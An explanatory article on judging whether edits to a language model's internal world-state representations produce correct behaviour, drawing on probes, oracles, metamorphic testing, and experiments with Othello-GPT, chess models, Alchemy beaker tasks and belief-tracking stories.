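# Judging whether an edit to a language model's internal world state produced the correct behavior

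## What a test of an edit must establish, and why ordinary text makes it hard

A language model is a neural network that reads text and assigns each token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. It generates text by repeatedly choosing a token, adding it to the text and running again. As it processes text, the network often keeps an internal record of the situation described, such as which squares of a board hold a piece, which beaker is empty or whether a door is open. This record is called the world state. Researchers can change parts of it without changing the text, mainly to find out whether the model relies on the record when it produces the next word.

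Judging an edit requires knowing what the model should write once the situation has changed, and for most text no rules determine this. For example, a story might begin: *Ruth carried the parcel down the corridor. The workshop door was open. When she reached it, she* … An ordinary model will put much of its probability on words like "walked" or "stepped". Suppose a researcher now changes the model's record of the door from open to locked. Some continuations plainly become worse, but it is much harder to say which one is now right.

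### Reading a state and changing it

Each token starts as a vector, a list of numbers, which the network's layers revise one after another. In the GPT models that Meng, Bau and colleagues studied in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), every layer adds two terms to the vector. One comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the other comes from a small feed-forward network. The final vector at the last token determines the probabilities for the next token. The intermediate vectors are called activations. The model computes them anew each time it runs on a text, while the weights, the parameters learned in training, stay the same.

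People can't read the state of a door directly from a model's activations, so researchers train a probe, a small classifier that takes activations as input and returns a property of the world state. For Ruth's door, they would collect many stories with open and locked doors, record the activations at the end of each, and train the classifier to tell the two groups apart. High accuracy on new stories shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. Good enough instruments might recover the word from the ripples, but the pond would still not represent the word. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, suggest that the activations might consist of two parts, one holding an accurate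 picture of the world and the other feeding all the later layers. A probe would then succeed by reading the first part, even though that part had no effect on the output.

Hence the edit. An activation edit runs the probe's training backwards, in a sense: the classifier stays fixed, and the researcher adjusts the activations x in small steps until the probe's reading p(x) matches the desired state S′:

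x ← x − α · ∂L(p(x), S′)/∂x

Here L measures how far the reading is from S′, and α sets the size of the step. The network then continues from the altered vector. An activation edit like this doesn't carry over to the next run, so it suits temporary circumstances such as the state of Ruth's door. A weight edit changes the model's parameters and so affects every later run, which suits lasting facts. For example, ROME, the weight-editing method of Meng and colleagues, rewrites one matrix in one layer so that the model places Seattle's Space Needle in Paris whenever a text mentions the tower.

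### The inference behind the test

Most tests that edit activations through a probe rest on the same short argument:

1. A probe reads the state S from the activations (the door is open).
2. After the edit, the probe reads S′ (the door is locked).
3. The correct outputs for S′ are O′.
4. The model produces O′.

Therefore the model uses its record of the state in choosing what to write.

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) states this test in almost the same form for a network trained on transcripts of the board game Othello, where the rules settle which moves are legal after an edit. It also requires that the new predictions match the edited board and not match the predictions recorded for the original one. The second condition is needed because some continuations fit both states. If Ruth "put the parcel down", the continuation fits both a locked door and an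 open one, so it is no evidence that the edit did anything.

A probe reading of S′ after the edit needs a separate check, because an edit tuned to change one probe's output may change little else. In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) therefore train a second set of probes on separate data and use them to evaluate the edit. They measure completeness as 1 − δ(P̂, P\*), where P̂ is the second probe's distribution over the possible states after the edit, P\* is the intended distribution (all of the probability on "locked", say), and δ is the distance between the two on a scale from 0 to 1.

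The claim about the correct outputs must come from an oracle, a procedure independent of the model under test that gives the right outputs for any world state. A probe can't supply it. Canby and colleagues have an oracle because they chose sentences in which English grammar determines the correct verb form. In "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door", the correct form is "locks", and after an edit that changes the subject from singular to plural, it is "lock". No comparable rule determines what Ruth does next.

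One way around the problem is to aim the edit directly at the output words. *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) does this without a probe, by pushing the activations in the direction that raises the score of a target word ("are") and lowers that of the original ("is"). The method also accepts sets of words, such as "are" and "were" against "is" and "was". This is a sensible way to control a model, but it is a weaker premise in the argument above because the edit is built to produce the expected output. An edit made through a probe does not target the output words directly, so a change in them is informative.

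Even a correct output leaves some doubt about what the edit shows. Millière and Buckner ask for evidence that merely disturbing the network could not explain the change in behavior. Li and colleagues (2025) point out that a network may combine a world model with rules of thumb, in which case a successful edit explains only part of its behavior.

### Four questions to ask after an edit

Asking whether an edit worked raises at least four questions, and an edit can do well on one but badly on the others. Recent work on other kinds of network has begun to score them separately. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) edits a network that predicts how a simulated scene unfolds, and accepts an edit only if it meets separate criteria for the target, preservation, physical validity and specificity.

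One test is whether the targeted output changed. For example, given "The workshop door was", the edited model should assign a higher probability to "locked" than to "open". This is easy to measure, but a bad edit can easily pass. When Meng and colleagues used several editing methods to make a model say that the physicist Pierre Curie worked in medicine, one of the older methods made it write that he "wrote medicine medicine medicine", and so on, which contains the target word but makes no sense.

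A test must also establish whether the consequences of the edited fact changed. With the door locked, Ruth cannot simply walk in, and a colleague inside may be unable to get out. These further facts are the ripple effects of the edit. *Better Think Thrice* (2026), on how language models handle counterfactual questions, distinguishes registering that the situation is now different from working out what follows. A model that writes "the door was locked" and then has Ruth walk through it has done only the first. *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (2026), which edits a model's representation of an agent's mental state, warns that one correct prediction after the edit does not show that the whole later course of events would follow.

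A test must also establish that everything else stayed the same. Ruth should still be holding a parcel, and the corridor should still be a corridor. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) calls this the same-world constraint. Changing the direction of a robot's grasp should alter how the object moves afterwards, but not its mass or the lighting, and a plausible result still fails if such things shift unnoticed. The outcome of this check depends heavily on which facts the tester picks. On a benchmark of facts unrelated to the edit, Meng and colleagues found that plain further training on the new fact did almost no harm, with accuracy falling from 24.2% to 23.2%. They then built a benchmark from neighboring subjects, for which the old answer is true and should remain so. There, the share of cases in which the model still preferred the true answer fell from 78.1% to 40.4%. A test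 of Ruth's story should therefore check nearby details, such as the workshop window or the door across the corridor, rather than unrelated facts such as the capital of France.

It is hard for an edit to change its target fully without also changing other things. Canby and colleagues call the first goal completeness and the second selectivity, and every method they tested on BERT, an older language model, traded one off against the other. They combine the two scores with a harmonic mean, 2CS/(C + S), which is close to zero if either score is. With an ordinary average, an edit that did nothing could still score fairly well because it left everything else unchanged.

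Meng and colleagues test whether the text is still fluent by measuring how varied its word pairs and triples are, since variety drops when a model starts repeating itself. This measure detects "medicine medicine medicine" but not "she walked straight in", which is fluent English but wrong about the door.

### Three gaps in ordinary text

Ruth might try the handle, knock, swear, go back for the key or sit down on the parcel. All of these fit a locked door, and no list could include every continuation that does. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, lists open-ended output and the existence of many valid responses among the reasons human labelers may not agree on what a correct answer looks like. A tester can instead judge one aspect of the text. In a classic example, retold in the 2025 paper by Li and colleagues, a single neuron was edited in a network trained on Amazon reviews.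 Human labelers found that fixing the neuron at zero produced negative reviews and fixing it at one produced positive ones. They did not have to decide which review was correct. For Ruth, the equivalent question is whether the continuation treats the door as locked. This standard is manageable, but it requires a human or machine reader to interpret the output before it can be scored.

The second gap is that the story does not determine what follows from the edit, and narrowing the question does not help with this. The printed text still reads "The workshop door was open". If the door is locked when Ruth arrives, perhaps someone locked it while she was walking and may still be nearby. Perhaps it locks by itself. Perhaps Ruth has the key, in which case "she let herself in" is a good continuation, and a scorer who counts every entry into the workshop as a failure will be wrong. *A Definition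 and Roadmap for World Models* gives the standard formal recipe: hold the background circumstances u fixed, replace the mechanism that determined X with the setting X = x, and compute the resulting value of Y. This requires u and the mechanisms, and a three-sentence story supplies neither. There are theories of how to fill in the rest, but the tester has to choose one. Observation will not settle what follows either, because no one wrote down how the story went with the door locked.

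The third gap is that the unedited model makes mistakes too. Before any edit, the model in the Pierre Curie example described Robert Millikan, another physicist, as an astronomer. After the ROME edit, it still placed Millikan in astronomy. Meng and colleagues rightly count that as a success, even though the output is false, because the edit was meant to leave Millikan alone. Totals can also mislead if the model's earlier mistakes are counted as damage from the edit. After ROME edits, the model preferred the true answer for 75.4% of neighboring subjects, compared with 78.1% for the unedited model, so the net loss was under three points.

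A fair baseline for Ruth would be the same model reading the same story with "locked" written in place of "open". If the model still has her walk through the door, the edit did not cause the error. This comparison is useful, but it only checks the edit against the model's own behavior. Agreement shows that the edit had the same effect as changing the word, but does not show whether either output is good.

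### The oracle problem and metamorphic testing

Software engineers faced this difficulty long before language models existed. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, define a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes correct from incorrect behavior, and the oracle problem as the difficulty of doing so for a given input. Liu, Kuo and colleagues, in *How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?*, write that the problem arises when an oracle "either does not exist, or exists but is too expensive to be used". A program may lack an oracle because it was written to compute an answer that nobody had yet. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) counts language models among the systems with this problem.

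Barr and colleagues also define two terms that apply to the locked-door example. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. A list of five approved next words for Ruth may be sound, but it is far from complete. A rule that accepts any fluent sentence is close to complete but very unsound. They note that when automatic methods run out, a person has to judge.

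The usual remedy is metamorphic testing, which Tsong Yueh Chen and two colleagues proposed in 1998. It checks whether several outputs relate to each other as they should, rather than whether one output matches a known correct answer. *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) gives the stock example of a program that computes sines. Few people know offhand whether −0.5365 is the right value for sin(12), but everyone can look up that sin(x) = sin(π − x), so the tester runs the program on 12 and on π − 12 and compares the results. If they differ by more than rounding error, the tester can tell that the program has a fault without knowing the correct value.

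The method can also be applied to language. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) collects 191 such relations from earlier papers, including the rule that rewording an input should not change the answer. In one test, a version of GPT-4 classified a statement as neither following from a given sentence nor contradicting it. After a paraphrase, it classified the statement as following. At least one answer must be wrong, even if we don't know which. The team ran about 560,000 tests of 36 relations on three models, all since superseded, and found violations in 18% of the tests on average. They then examined 937 violations by hand, and only about 62% were real faults. In many of the others, a paraphrase had changed the meaning, or the two outputs differed but were both acceptable. The ambiguity of language that made the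 oracle hard to build therefore also makes the relations less reliable.

For an edit, this becomes a consistency check. The tester asks the edited model whether Ruth can walk straight in, then whether she needs a key, and sees whether the answers are compatible. The tester then rewords both questions and asks again. If the model samples its output at random, the answers may not match exactly, so the tester has to compare their distributions or their gist.

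A consistency check can expose a failed edit, but passing it doesn't prove that the edit succeeded. In *Metamorphic testing*, Chen, Kuo and colleagues call metamorphic relations "necessary properties" of the function under test. A program meant to compute sine that returns zero for every input still satisfies sin(x) = sin(π − x). Similarly, if an edit had no effect, the model can still answer every question about the workshop consistently while treating the door as open throughout.

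## Othello: the rules list the correct moves after an edit

In the board game Othello, a short program can list every correct continuation, which no one can do for Ruth's story. Two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. A legal move traps at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change color. The program can compute the legal moves from just the board position and whose turn it is. The rules are therefore a sound and complete oracle for whether a move is legal.

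Li and colleagues trained an eight-layer GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game is a list of squares, such as "C5, C6", and the training data includes no boards or rules. The trained network, Othello-GPT, ranks an illegal move first in 0.01% of positions, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorized games can't explain this. The researchers chose one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, and trained the network again, and the error rate was still 0.02%.

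For each square, they then trained a probe with one hidden layer to classify the square as black, white or empty. At the best layer, the probes were wrong 1.7% of the time. To flip a disc, they applied the gradient update described above to the activations at the last token, which is the latest move. They changed the output of layer 4, ran layer 5, changed its output, and so on through layer 8. They left the activations at earlier moves unchanged.

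### Counting the errors

If the edited board has N legal moves, the tester takes the network's N most probable moves. The error is the number of illegal moves in that list (false positives) plus the number of legal moves missing from it (false negatives).

For example, suppose Black opens at C5 (row C, column 5), which turns the white disc on D5 black. Black now holds C5, D4, D5 and E5, while White has only E4. White can reply at C4, C6 or E6. An edit inside the network then flips D4 to white. On the edited board, White's legal moves are B6, C6, D6, E6 and F6, so N is 5. If the network's top five moves are C6, D6, E6, F6 and C4, the error is 2, because they include one illegal move (C4) and miss one legal move (B6). Without the edit, the top five would be the three original replies and two moves with almost no probability. The error would be 2, 4 or 6, depending on whether two, one or neither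 of those extra moves is legal on the edited board.

The score tests the target of the edit and its surroundings together. In the example, C4 has to leave the list, three new moves have to enter it, and C6 and E6 have to stay. The error is always even, because each illegal move in a list of N takes the place of a legal one and so adds two to the error.

Li and colleagues ran 1,000 cases in which legal play could reach the edited board and 1,000 in which it could not. The average error was 0.12 for the reachable boards and 0.06 for the unreachable ones, compared with 2.68 and 2.59 without the edit. Since a single mistake adds 2 to the error, the network must have produced exactly the right list in at least 94% of the reachable cases and 97% of the unreachable ones.

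### Boards that no game can reach

No game can reach the edited board in the example, because it has five discs split three to two, and any opening move leaves Black with four discs and White with one. The baseline suggested for Ruth, where the same model reads the story with "locked" in place of "open", won't work here, because there is no list of moves leading to the edited board for the network to read. Recorded games don't include this board either, so the correct moves can only come from an oracle that works directly from the board.

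Unreachable boards are also a strong test, because the network never saw one and so cannot have learned which moves tend to follow it. If its predictions are still right, it is probably working out the legal moves from its record of the squares. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026), a paper on when researchers may credit a system with cognitive abilities, accepts the Othello edits as evidence that the network learned a representation of the board that plays a role in its predictions. It argues that calling this a "world model", as the computer scientist Andrew Ng did, doesn't by itself justify any broader claim that the network understands the world. That seems right to me, because the edits concern one narrow domain.

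Researchers don't all mean the same thing by a possible board. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, reject edited boards that contain disconnected groups of discs. The example board passes that check, although no game leads to it. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, settled the matter by exhaustive search. Of 1,000 edited boards, 441 were reachable and 555 were not, and the search ran out of budget on four. They scored each edit by its distance from two correct answers:

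Edit Index = (d_original − d_edited) / (d_original + d_edited)

Here d_original is the distance between the network's prediction and the correct prediction for the original board, and d_edited is the distance to the correct prediction for the edited board. Both distances include only the squares whose legality changes. A score of −1 means the edit did nothing, and +1 means it worked perfectly. A simple linear edit scored +0.79 on reachable boards and +0.84 on unreachable ones, so reachability made little difference.

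It can make a difference under other rules. Brodjian and colleagues trained the same kind of network on three simplified games. In some, a player may place a disc on any square next to one of their own, and in some, trapped discs keep their color. They tried a linear edit, a gradient edit and an "inverse map", a small network that takes a board and produces a full set of activations to write into one layer. The table gives the Edit Index for each.

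| Rules | Linear edit | Gradient edit | Inverse map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard Othello | +0.82 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent placement, discs flip | +0.35 | −0.06 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent placement, no flipping | −0.23 | −0.96 | −0.03 |
| Standard placement, no flipping | −0.95 | −0.97 | −0.93 |

In the last game, every match fills the same checkerboard pattern in a different order, so a disc's square determines its color. A probe reads this board perfectly, even from an untrained network, yet every edit fails. The rules still define the legal moves after a disc changes color, but the training games contain no evidence about those moves, because no disc on that square ever had the other color. A network could predict these games perfectly without learning which moves the oracle counts as correct after the edit, so the failed edits are weak evidence about how well the network tracks the game.

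In the third game, the edited boards are also unreachable, but an inverse map trained only on positions from the same point in the game scored +0.86. The network could respond correctly, and the earlier attempts had failed because of how the edit was made.

### When later layers restore the old board

In an appendix, Li and colleagues describe flipping the disc on C4 in the activations after layer 5. The probe then read the new color, but one layer later it read the old color again. When they repeated the edit at each layer, the network stopped changing the disc back after a few repetitions.

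The likely cause is that the model attends to the earlier moves, whose activations still fit the original board. Ruth's story has the same problem because the word "open" remains in the text and every later layer can use it.

A single edit that leaves the output unchanged is therefore weak evidence that the network doesn't use its record of the board. A tester should first apply the probe again at later layers. If the probe detects the old state there, the edit didn't last, and the experiment hasn't yet tested whether the network uses the record. If it detects the new state through the last layer, the edit may have been made at too late a layer. Li and colleagues found that editing only the deepest layers changed the probe's reading but left too little computation afterward to change the moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that edits worked mostly in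 the middle layers and early in games, even though probes are close to their most accurate in the last few layers.

These late failures also suggest that repeated edits don't simply push the network toward the right moves without using its internal representation of the board. If they did, edits close to the output should work especially well.

Later experiments show that repeating the edit at several layers isn't always necessary. Nanda found in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the network records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. When squares are labeled "mine" and "theirs", a probe can tell the two apart using a single direction in the activations. Nanda reversed the activations along that direction at layer 4, with no further edits, and the predicted moves changed largely as they should.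 In one case this failed at layer 4 but worked at layer 3.

These were individual examples. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) used the top-N score on 1,000 cases, this time adding the direction at every layer. The average error was 0.10, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method. They also erased discs, which the rules never allow, with an error of 0.02. Adding one fixed vector is much less likely than gradient descent to produce odd activations that happen to satisfy the probe, so these results make the original finding more convincing. The edit worked only when they applied it at enough layers, and they suggest that either information from earlier layers survives the edit or the network repairs its own computation.

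In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin (2024) replaced the entire activation vector at one layer with a vector computed from a different game's board. Across about 28,000 trials, this worked best after layers 4 and 5. With earlier replacements, the board mostly reverted to the original game, and later replacements lacked information that the network needed to work out the moves.

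Brodjian and colleagues found the same two layers and tested why. They stopped the network from attending to earlier moves from a given layer onward. This raised the loss by only 0.013 nats (a unit of prediction error) when it started at layer 7, by 0.076 at layer 6, and by more than 0.258 at layer 5 or earlier. The network has therefore gathered most of what it needs from the game so far by about layer 5, and a board written at that point is less likely to be overwritten.

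A tester should try several layers before concluding that an edit has failed. Trying many settings and reporting the best one can make a method look better than it is, so the tester should choose the layer on one set of cases and report results on another. Brodjian and colleagues did this as a check, and their conclusions held.

Even a successful edit may last only one prediction. In Rayworld, a simulated world of two moving discs that Brodjian and colleagues also studied, an edit that moved a disc scored +0.61 on the next frame and −0.63 on the one after, because the network had gone back to the original history. The Othello score covers a single move, so it would not detect this reversal. In Ruth's story, an edit that locks the door might likewise affect only the next word.

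An edit can also change more than the tester intended. Baldwin flipped the disc on A1, which should not have affected the legal moves. The network then gave a low probability to B4, even though B4 was legal. The probe showed that the edit had also flipped B2. B4 is illegal on a board with both discs flipped, so the prediction was correct for that board. Because the rules apply to any board, a tester can score the output against both the intended board and the board that the probe reads after the edit. A good score against only the second board suggests that the edit was imprecise, and a bad score against both suggests a problem in how the network uses the board.

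### Legal moves without probabilities

The rules determine which moves are legal but not how likely each one should be. The top-N score uses only the ranking of the moves, not their probabilities. In Nanda's examples, a legal move typically had a log probability of about −2, or 14%, and an illegal one about −11, or 0.002%. An edit might raise a newly legal move from −11 to −4, or roughly 2%. Nanda reasonably counts this thousandfold increase as a major effect. The edit would get a perfect top-N score even though the move is still about seven times less likely than the other legal moves.

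Lee and colleagues count a move as predicted if its probability exceeds 1%. The tester therefore doesn't have to specify how many moves the network should predict, but a move with a probability of only 2% still counts. By this measure, their edits produced almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once. For each test case, they tried every combination of ten strengths per edited square. This shows that a suitable setting exists for each board, but not that one setting would work for all of them.

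A stricter test checks the probability of each move. Brodjian and colleagues generated their games by choosing every move at random from the legal ones, so the correct prediction gives each legal move an equal probability. In the example above, that is 20% for each of White's five moves. They measured how much an edit reduced the error over the whole board, with 1 meaning a perfect match and 0 no improvement. The linear edit scored 0.70 on standard Othello. It removed most of the error, but a substantial error remained that a list of top moves could hide. Equal probabilities would be the wrong standard for games between people, who don't choose their moves at random.

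Baldwin instead simulated players that each favored one corner of the board. They chose the legal move closest to that corner 80% of the time and a random legal move otherwise. With five legal moves, the favored move should get a probability of 84% and the others 4% each. After Baldwin edited the preference from the top left to the top right, the newly favored move ranked first, but the previously favored one still ranked above the other legal moves. A stronger edit made the network give similar probabilities to legal and illegal moves. If Baldwin had checked only whether the moves were legal, the weaker edit would have looked completely successful.

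The set of legal moves is sometimes uncertain. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on a mixture of Othello variants with different rules. Early in a game, the same list of moves can fit two variants but lead to different boards. The correct prediction then combines the legal moves of both games, weighted by the probability of each game given the moves so far. They found that a probe trained on one variant could edit boards in another almost as well as that variant's own probe. A tester scoring such an edit needs to know which game the network should be playing, and the edited board alone doesn't show this.

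### Expert games and chess

Li and colleagues also trained a network on about 112,000 games from online collections of championship play. Because these players were trying to win, legality is only a small part of what the network should predict. They edited each square in turn and measured how much the probability of the move the network rated most likely fell. The squares that mattered in the network trained on random games were mostly those that made the move legal, while many other squares also mattered in the network trained on expert games. That is plausible, since a good player considers the whole board, but we can't tell from the rules whether the size or even the direction of each effect is correct.

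Karvonen (2024) faced the same difficulty with chess in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*. Karvonen trained 8-layer and 16-layer networks on 16 million games between human players. In each of 5,000 positions, Karvonen deleted a piece that the network was about to move from its internal board by subtracting the piece's probe direction, then sampled five moves. For the larger network, the share of moves that were legal on the edited board rose from 40.5% to 92.0%.

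This test is easier than the one for Othello because it penalizes illegal moves but not the omission of legal ones, so a network could do well just by not moving the deleted piece. The edit seems to have done more than that. Only 85.4% of the edited network's moves were legal on the original board, so at least 6.6% must have been legal only on the edited board. These would include moves onto the square that the deleted piece had occupied. But the edit also made the positions of other pawns less distinct, and the legal-move rate doesn't measure such damage directly.

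Karvonen also edited the network's estimate of how good the players were. To find the direction that represents skill, Karvonen compared average activations in 2,000 games between strong players and 2,000 between weak ones, and also used a probe trained to tell the two groups apart. The rules of chess don't determine which move a stronger player would choose, so Karvonen had the edited networks play 5,000 games against the weakest level of Stockfish, a chess program. From the normal starting position, the larger network won 69.6% of its games without an edit, 72.3% with added skill and 11.9% with reduced skill. When the games began with 20 random moves, added skill raised its win rate from 16.7% to 43.2%. The random opening may have resembled weak play, leading the unedited network to continue in the same style.

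The win rate shows that the edit changed the strength of play in the intended direction, but not whether any particular move was the one a stronger player would have made. An edit could raise the win rate even if it made some decisions worse.

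## Beakers and short belief stories: a simulator or causal model gives the answers

If a text describes a situation simple enough to simulate, a program can replace game rules as the oracle and determine which continuations make sense. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) tested an edit this way a year before the Othello experiments.

The Alchemy task uses a row of beakers containing colored liquids. Each text lists what every beaker holds (for example, "the first beaker has 2 green"), then gives instructions to drain, pour or mix the contents. The instructions have fixed effects, so a simulator can compute the contents of every beaker after each one.

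They trained two language models, BART and T5, to write the next instruction. Both are tiny by today's standards. In each model, an encoder turns the text into one vector per token, and a decoder uses those vectors to write the continuation.

Many different instructions could reasonably come next, so Li, Nye and Andreas define CONT(x) as the set of all acceptable continuations of a text x. If the first beaker is empty at the end of x, CONT(x) contains no draining, pouring or mixing that involves that beaker. The test only requires checking whether a given instruction belongs to the set, which a program can do.

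### Combining two texts

The edit combines activations from two texts, x₁ and x₂, which start with the same list of beakers. Text x₁ continues with an instruction to drain the first beaker, and x₂ with an instruction to drain the second. The words that first describe the second beaker, such as "the second beaker has 3 red", have different vectors in the two texts because the encoder computes each word's vector from the whole text, including the later instruction. Li, Nye and Andreas had found that probes could decode the beaker's current contents from these vectors, but almost nothing about it from the vectors describing other beakers.

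They therefore replaced the vectors describing the second beaker in the encoding of x₁ with those from x₂. In the combined encoding, both beakers should be empty, although neither text describes this state. If the decoder relies on this encoded state, its next instruction should leave both beakers alone, so it should belong to both CONT(x₁) and CONT(x₂). The table gives the percentage of instructions that met each condition, with BART's figure first and T5's second.

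| Encoding | In both sets | In CONT(x₁) | In CONT(x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁: first beaker drained | 20.4 / 37.9 | 96.2 / 93.0 | 21.6 / 40.8 |
| x₂: second beaker drained | 16.1 / 29.1 | 24.1 / 37.9 | 87.7 / 87.2 |
| Combined: both should be empty | 57.7 / 75.4 | 86.7 / 86.8 | 64.8 / 84.5 |

After the edit, 57.7% of BART's instructions and 75.4% of T5's were acceptable in both contexts, compared with at most 20.4% and 37.9% without it. The first beaker should have stayed empty, but the edit reduced the share of instructions consistent with it being empty by 9.5 percentage points for BART and 6.2 for T5.

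In the original Alchemy data, people wrote the instructions in their own words. To check instructions automatically, Li, Nye and Andreas had to train the models on instructions generated from fixed templates, which a program could easily interpret. Templated text also seems to be easier for the models to follow. A probe recovered the contents of every beaker from BART in 35.9% of cases on templated text, compared with 7.6% on the human-written version. The edit might therefore work less well on ordinary instructions.

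Like Karvonen's chess test, this test doesn't penalize a model for leaving out acceptable options. A model that always drained the fourth beaker would pass whenever that beaker held enough liquid.

### Comparing the edit with a reworded prompt

BART's 57.7% looks poor, but it's hard to judge without knowing how well BART does when no one has edited it. Even when the text itself drains the second beaker, 12.3% of BART's instructions are unacceptable. A fairer standard is the baseline suggested for Ruth, in which the same unedited model reads a text that states the new situation. The tester can then calculate how much of the possible improvement the edit achieved:

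share recovered = (edited − unedited) / (new text − unedited)

For the second beaker, x₁ gives the unedited score and x₂ gives the score with the new text. The edit raised both models' scores by about 43 points. For T5 this was (84.5 − 40.8) / (87.2 − 40.8), or 94% of the possible improvement, so the edit was nearly as effective as changing the text. For BART it was (64.8 − 21.6) / (87.7 − 21.6), or 65%.

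These figures are approximate because x₂ drains only the second beaker. The right comparison would be a text that drains both, which Li, Nye and Andreas didn't include. With two beakers to avoid, the unedited model would have more chances to go wrong and might score lower, which would make the edits look better.

If the edited model does badly but the same model does well when it reads the new text, the model can respond correctly and the edit is at fault. Faulty edits probably account for most of BART's shortfall. If the model does badly in both cases, it can't handle the new situation, and the tester learns little about the edit. If the edited model does much better than the model reading the new text, the edit may be pushing the output toward the expected words instead of changing the record of the situation.

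As with Ruth's door, matching behavior after the edit and after reading the new text doesn't show that the behavior is correct. If BART tries to pour from an empty beaker in both cases, the edit has reproduced its mistake. The Alchemy simulator would detect the mistake, but there is no simulator for Ruth's story.

The wording of the new text can also affect the output. An instruction to drain the second beaker empties it but also mentions it just before the model writes, and that mention alone might affect which beaker the model mentions next. The tester can write several versions, such as one that drains the beaker earlier and one that lists it as empty from the start. If the model's outputs differ noticeably between these versions, an equally large difference between the edited model's output and any one of these outputs is not evidence against the edit. The same precaution applies to free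 text, where human readers have to score both outputs.

### A causal model of a belief story

A simulator can determine what follows from a situation, but some edits change an intermediate step in the network's computation that no text describes. For example, a network answering a question about a story might first compute that the answer is the second drink mentioned, then retrieve the word. If a researcher changes "second" to "first" inside the network, no fact about the story determines what it should write. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) wrote their hypothesis about the network as a small program to get an expected answer.

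In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model must say what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that character neither filled it nor saw it filled. The researchers wrote new stories because existing ones tend to stop making sense when a detail changes. In one story from the BigToM benchmark, opening a gate releases water and causes a flood, so the rest of the story doesn't work if the gate stays closed. In the new stories, the researchers could change each character, container and drink independently.

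Their program, which they call a causal model, works in four steps:

1. Number the characters, containers and drinks in order of appearance. Bob, the bottle and beer are first, and Carla, the cup and coffee are second.
2. Attach to each drink the numbers of its character and container.
3. For a question about Carla and the cup, find the drink with the matching numbers and return that drink's own number, which is "second".
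4. Look up the drink with that number and answer "coffee".

Causal abstraction is a way of testing whether the network computes its answer like this. The researcher runs both the network and the causal model on two stories. In the causal model, the researcher gives one variable the value it had in the other story and lets the remaining steps run. In the network, the researcher copies over the activations that are thought to hold that variable. This edit is an interchange intervention, and the causal model's answer is the expected output. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the proportion of cases in which the network and the causal model agree:

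IIA = (1/n) Σᵢ 1[N(oᵢ, A ← A(cᵢ)) = H(oᵢ, A ← A(cᵢ))]

Here N is the network, H is the causal model, oᵢ is the original story and cᵢ is the story that supplies the new value. The expression A ← A(cᵢ) means that the variable A takes its value from cᵢ, and 1[·] equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't.

Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. In the original story, the answer is "coffee". In the other story, Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea, and Bob then fills the bottle with some other drink, so the answer is "tea". Prakash and colleagues copied the activations at the colon after "Answer", just before the model replies, from the tea story into the coffee story.

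The expected result depends on what those activations hold. If they already contain the word, the answer should change to "tea". If they contain only the number from step 3, the edit changes "second" to "first", and the network should look up the first drink in the original story, which is beer. "Beer" is the wrong answer to the question in both stories, so predicting it requires a hypothesis about the intermediate steps.

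In Llama-3-70B, copying the activations at any layer from 34 to 52 consistently produced "beer". Beyond layer 56, it produced "tea" in all 80 pairs of stories, an IIA of 1. The network therefore seems to look up the word between layers 52 and 56.

This is stronger evidence than researchers usually get from copying activations. In the standard procedure Millière and Buckner describe, a researcher copies activations from "The capital of France is" into the same sentence about Germany and checks whether the model answers "Paris". If it does, the copied activations affect the answer, but they may just contain the word "Paris". In the belief stories, the activations copied at layers 34 to 52 can't have contained the word "beer", because the tea story doesn't mention it.

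The causal model also predicts when an edit should have no effect. If a researcher changes the numbers assigned to the characters and containers where the story mentions them, the change should reach both the numbers attached to the drinks and the numbers in the question. The two still match, so the answer should stay the same. If the researcher also holds the activations at the drinks fixed, only the numbers in the question change, and the answer should switch to the other drink. Prakash and colleagues observed this switch in layers 20 to 34, but only with the drinks' activations fixed.

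They ran these tests only on stories that the unedited model answered correctly. Llama-3-70B got about 95% right when the stories said nothing about who could see whom. Two other models, Llama-3.1-405B and Qwen2.5-14B, showed the same pattern after edits. None of the three models consistently solved three-character stories that stated who could see whom, so the researchers didn't try edits on those. That was sensible, because a failed edit would have shown little if the model couldn't solve the unedited story.

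They also found signs of the same steps in BigToM, but the numbers lay along different directions in the activations there. So an edit designed for one kind of story may not work in another, even if the network solves both the same way.

### Whether the edit or the causal model is wrong

Pouring from an empty beaker is a mistake however the network works, but "beer" is the expected answer only if the network works as the causal model supposes. If Llama had answered "coffee", the edit might have failed, or the causal model might be wrong because the network doesn't number the drinks at all.

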